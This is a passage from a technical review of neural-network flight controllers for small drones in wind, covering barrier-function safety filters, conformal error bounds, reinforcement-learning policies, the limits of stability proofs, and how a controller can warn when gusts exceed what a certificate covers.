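In familiar conditions, the combination of observer and network was clearly best. In the two unfamiliar conditions, the observer alone did better because it did not have to correct the network's mistakes. On the figure-eight, the network alone was worse than no correction at all. The observer still kept the combined system flying, whereas an earlier design that replaced the observer with a network could not complete the course. Retraining on 30 seconds of figure-eight data reduced the combined system's error to 0.9 cm.

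Lowering L_N from 1.0 to 0.5 cut the error beside the slope from 1.5 to 0.6 cm but raised the error on flat ground from 0.4 to 0.7 cm. Limiting how steeply the network can respond makes it fit the training data less well but reduces the harm caused by its errors.

### Neural Barriers

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses a control barrier function to keep a drone away from obstacles. The function is positive when the drone is at a safe distance and zero at the edge of the safe region. A conventional controller computes an acceleration, and a safety filter changes it as little as possible so that the drone can't cross that edge.

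For a drone facing a wall, with distance p to the wall, speed s away from it, commanded acceleration u and wind acceleration d, one such condition is

u + d + 6 · s + 9 · p ≥ 0.

A drone that always meets this condition, and does not start out approaching too fast, never reaches the wall. If it is half a metre away and approaching at 1 m/s, u + d must be at least 1.5 m/s². If a network estimates that the wind pushes the drone towards the wall at 0.9 m/s², and the estimate may be wrong by up to D = 0.3 m/s², the filter has to allow for 1.2 m/s² and command at least 2.7 m/s². A smaller D lets the drone fly closer to obstacles.

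The network learns the wind's effect during the flight, updating about twice a second in the simulated system. To set D, Pan and colleagues use conformal prediction and give recent errors more weight. The weighting matters because errors from a minute ago may come from a different wind, but it does not make successive errors exchangeable.

Nobody can measure the true wind force during a flight, so the main theorem derives D from errors in the predicted state. If those errors stay below q with probability at least 1 − α/2, the estimate of the force is within

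½ · (L_t · l_t + L_h · l_h) + (L_h + 2) · q

of the truth with probability at least 1 − α. L_t limits how steeply the true force changes with the drone's state, and l_t how fast the state changes. L_h and l_h are the same limits for the network and its predicted flight. The first term does not shrink as the drone collects data.

The paper allows the force to change over time, but the theorem's proof bounds that change by the change in the drone's state. A gust that hits a motionless drone changes the force before it changes the state, so the proof as written doesn't cover it. The theorem's probability also applies to each prediction separately, not to a whole flight.

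The flight tests used a 38-gram Crazyflie, which flew a figure-eight past two obstacles while three box fans produced a wind of 7.62 m/s. The filter had to keep the drone at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle. For these flights, Pan and colleagues set the probability at 90% and replaced the theorem's value of D with an approximation computed from changes in the measured velocity. In a simulation with a time-varying force, the filter had kept the drone an average of 2.6 metres from an obstacle's edge with the theorem's value and 0.36 metres with the approximation.

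| Safety filter | Time inside the 1-metre limit | Average distance outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case allowance estimated from flight data, no neural network | 0.06% | 27 cm |
| Earlier adaptive methods | 53% | 6 cm |
| Neural Barriers, four versions | 0.4–1.4% | 12–18 cm |

With the neural network, the drone flew closer to the obstacles but violated the required distance more often than with the worst-case allowance. In the worst of the four versions, the drone came about 12 cm too close on average at its nearest point, and in the other three it came less than 3 cm too close. The flights don't confirm the theorem's assumptions, because L_t describes the real air and the designers control only the network's steepness.

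### Policies that sense wind through its effects

In the systems described so far, the network estimates a force and a conventional controller computes the command. In *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vaidya and Keshavan (2025) train a policy that sets thrust and torques directly. A second network uses the last half second of states and actions to summarise the drone's properties and the wind in eight numbers, which the policy receives as extra input.

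Vaidya and Keshavan included winds of up to 2 m/s in training, and in simulation their policy coped with 10 m/s. In flight tests with a 39-gram Crazyflie, gusts of up to 2.5 m/s raised the average tracking error by 0.2 to 2.5 cm, depending on the path, from a base of 4 to 5 cm. Drag at 10 m/s is four times as strong as at 2.5 m/s by the linear rotor formula and 16 times as strong by the usual quadratic one, so these flights provide little evidence about the simulated result. Vaidya and Keshavan give no stability proof.

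Newer flight tests have reached higher wind speeds. In *GustPilot* (2026), a 50-gram Crazyflie flew through air blown by ducted fans at up to 7 m/s. The learned policy chose only the velocity, and a fast conventional controller on board rejected the disturbance. Policies trained with this controller earned more reward than those trained with a standard one, probably because the controller handled the wind and left mainly navigation to the policy.

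*Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) gives its policy an explicit estimate of the wind. In simulated turbulence, a network estimated the horizontal wind from the drone's motion with an RMS error of 0.40 m/s. In mean winds from 4 to 12 m/s, the policy with this estimate had 48% less tracking error than a simple controller without wind information. The estimate accounted for a small share of this improvement in light wind and about half in strong wind.

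### Proofs that assume wind ignores the drone

Some stability proofs hold for almost any network, as long as the disturbance comes from outside the system. Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, add a network to a conventional flight controller that is already stable. The network receives only the difference between the observed state and the state a model predicted. If the model is exact, that difference is the disturbance. A bounded disturbance then produces a bounded correction, which the stable controller can absorb whatever the network has learned.

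Drag breaks this argument because it depends on the drone's speed. Let x be the speed, and suppose the conventional controller gives x[t+1] = 0.5 · x[t] + c[t] + d[t], where c is the network's correction. Suppose also that the network overreacts and commands ten times the opposite of the last disturbance. If d is an outside gust of at most 1, then c is at most 10 and x never exceeds 22. The flight would be rough, but the loop is stable. If d is a drag of −0.1 · x[t], the loop becomes

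x[t+1] = 0.4 · x[t] + x[t−1],

and the speed grows by about 22% per step. Drag on its own would have slowed the drone, but together with this network it makes the loop unstable.

Pries and Ryll acknowledge that differences between the model and the real drone create such a feedback path, so the network's steepness must be limited. Choosing a sufficient limit requires knowing how strongly the unmodelled forces depend on the drone's state. Their controller, trained only in simulation, did follow a fast racing path on a real quadrotor.

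*Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the controller can measure the disturbance, and trains a policy and a Lyapunov function that both receive the current disturbance as an input. The disturbance must stay within known limits and change at a limited rate, because the Lyapunov function now changes with the wind as well as with the state. The method can in principle allow for strong wind, because the policy can respond to the measured value. But an onboard estimate always has some error. At 10 m/s, an error of 0.40 m/s in the wind leaves about 0.07 m/s² of drag acceleration unaccounted for on the 2 kg drone, or 25 times the limit of Wei and colleagues.

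Niloy and colleagues tested their method on a simulated quadrotor with three varying parameters. They searched for violations of the Lyapunov condition by following its gradient. They stopped training when fewer than 1% of the samples violated the condition, so the result is strong evidence but not a certificate.

| Study | Strongest disturbance | Flown or simulated | What the proof gives |
|---|---|---|---|
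| Wei and colleagues | 0.003 m/s², or about 0.6 m/s of wind | Simulated | State stays near the target, with certainty |
| O'Connell and colleagues | 12.1 m/s | Flown | Exponential stability |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ground effect and turbulence near the ground | Flown | Limited error if the disturbance changes at a limited rate |
| Pan and colleagues | 7.62 m/s | Flown, with an approximate error limit | Safe distance with a set probability, if forces vary smoothly with the state |
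| Vaidya and Keshavan | 10 m/s simulated, 2.5 m/s flown | Both | No proof |

### When the wind exceeds the limit

If the wind exceeds the assumed limit, the certificate no longer applies, but the drone doesn't necessarily fail. The effect depends on how much thrust the drone has left. Suppose the 2 kg drone can lean by at most 20° while holding its height. It can then hold its position in a steady wind of up to about 20 m/s. In a 25 m/s wind, no policy can stop it from drifting downwind at 5 m/s, which brings the wind speed relative to the drone back down to 20 m/s.

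An onboard estimate of the disturbance can give a warning when the wind is above the certified limit but below the physical one. Suppose a proof shows that the policy −2p − 3s keeps the drone within 25 cm of its target under disturbance accelerations of up to 0.5 m/s². A front then arrives and the wind jumps from zero to 10 m/s, which produces a disturbance of 0.92 m/s². The estimate from the simple observer above, running 50 times a second, passes 0.5 m/s² after about 0.16 seconds. The drone doesn't pass 25 cm until about 1.3 seconds after the front arrives, so it has more than a second to switch to a stronger controller, move away from a wall or begin to land.

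Real warnings would come later, because an observer has to smooth out sensor noise. An engineer also has to set the alarm below the certified limit to allow for errors in the estimate. If the estimate can be wrong by 0.1 m/s², the alarm for a limit of 0.5 m/s² has to sound at 0.4 m/s², and it will sometimes sound when the wind is still within the limit. A warning is impossible for very tight certificates. The wind estimator with an error of 0.40 m/s could hardly show whether the wind had passed 0.6 m/s.

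In Pan and colleagues' system, the response is partly automatic. When the network's recent predictions have been poor, D grows and the drone keeps a greater distance. But if the allowance for wind becomes so large that the required acceleration exceeds the motors' limits, no command satisfies the safety condition.

A disturbance observer can't identify the cause of a disturbance, because a heavier payload, a weak battery and a downward gust can all produce the same estimate. This hardly matters for cancelling the force, but it matters for deciding whether a certificate still applies, because a proof that covers a certain force may not cover a change in mass. False sensor readings are a worse problem. If someone tampers with the position signal so that it drifts slowly to one side, the observer's estimate will include wind that doesn't exist, and the controller will lean the drone against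 it.
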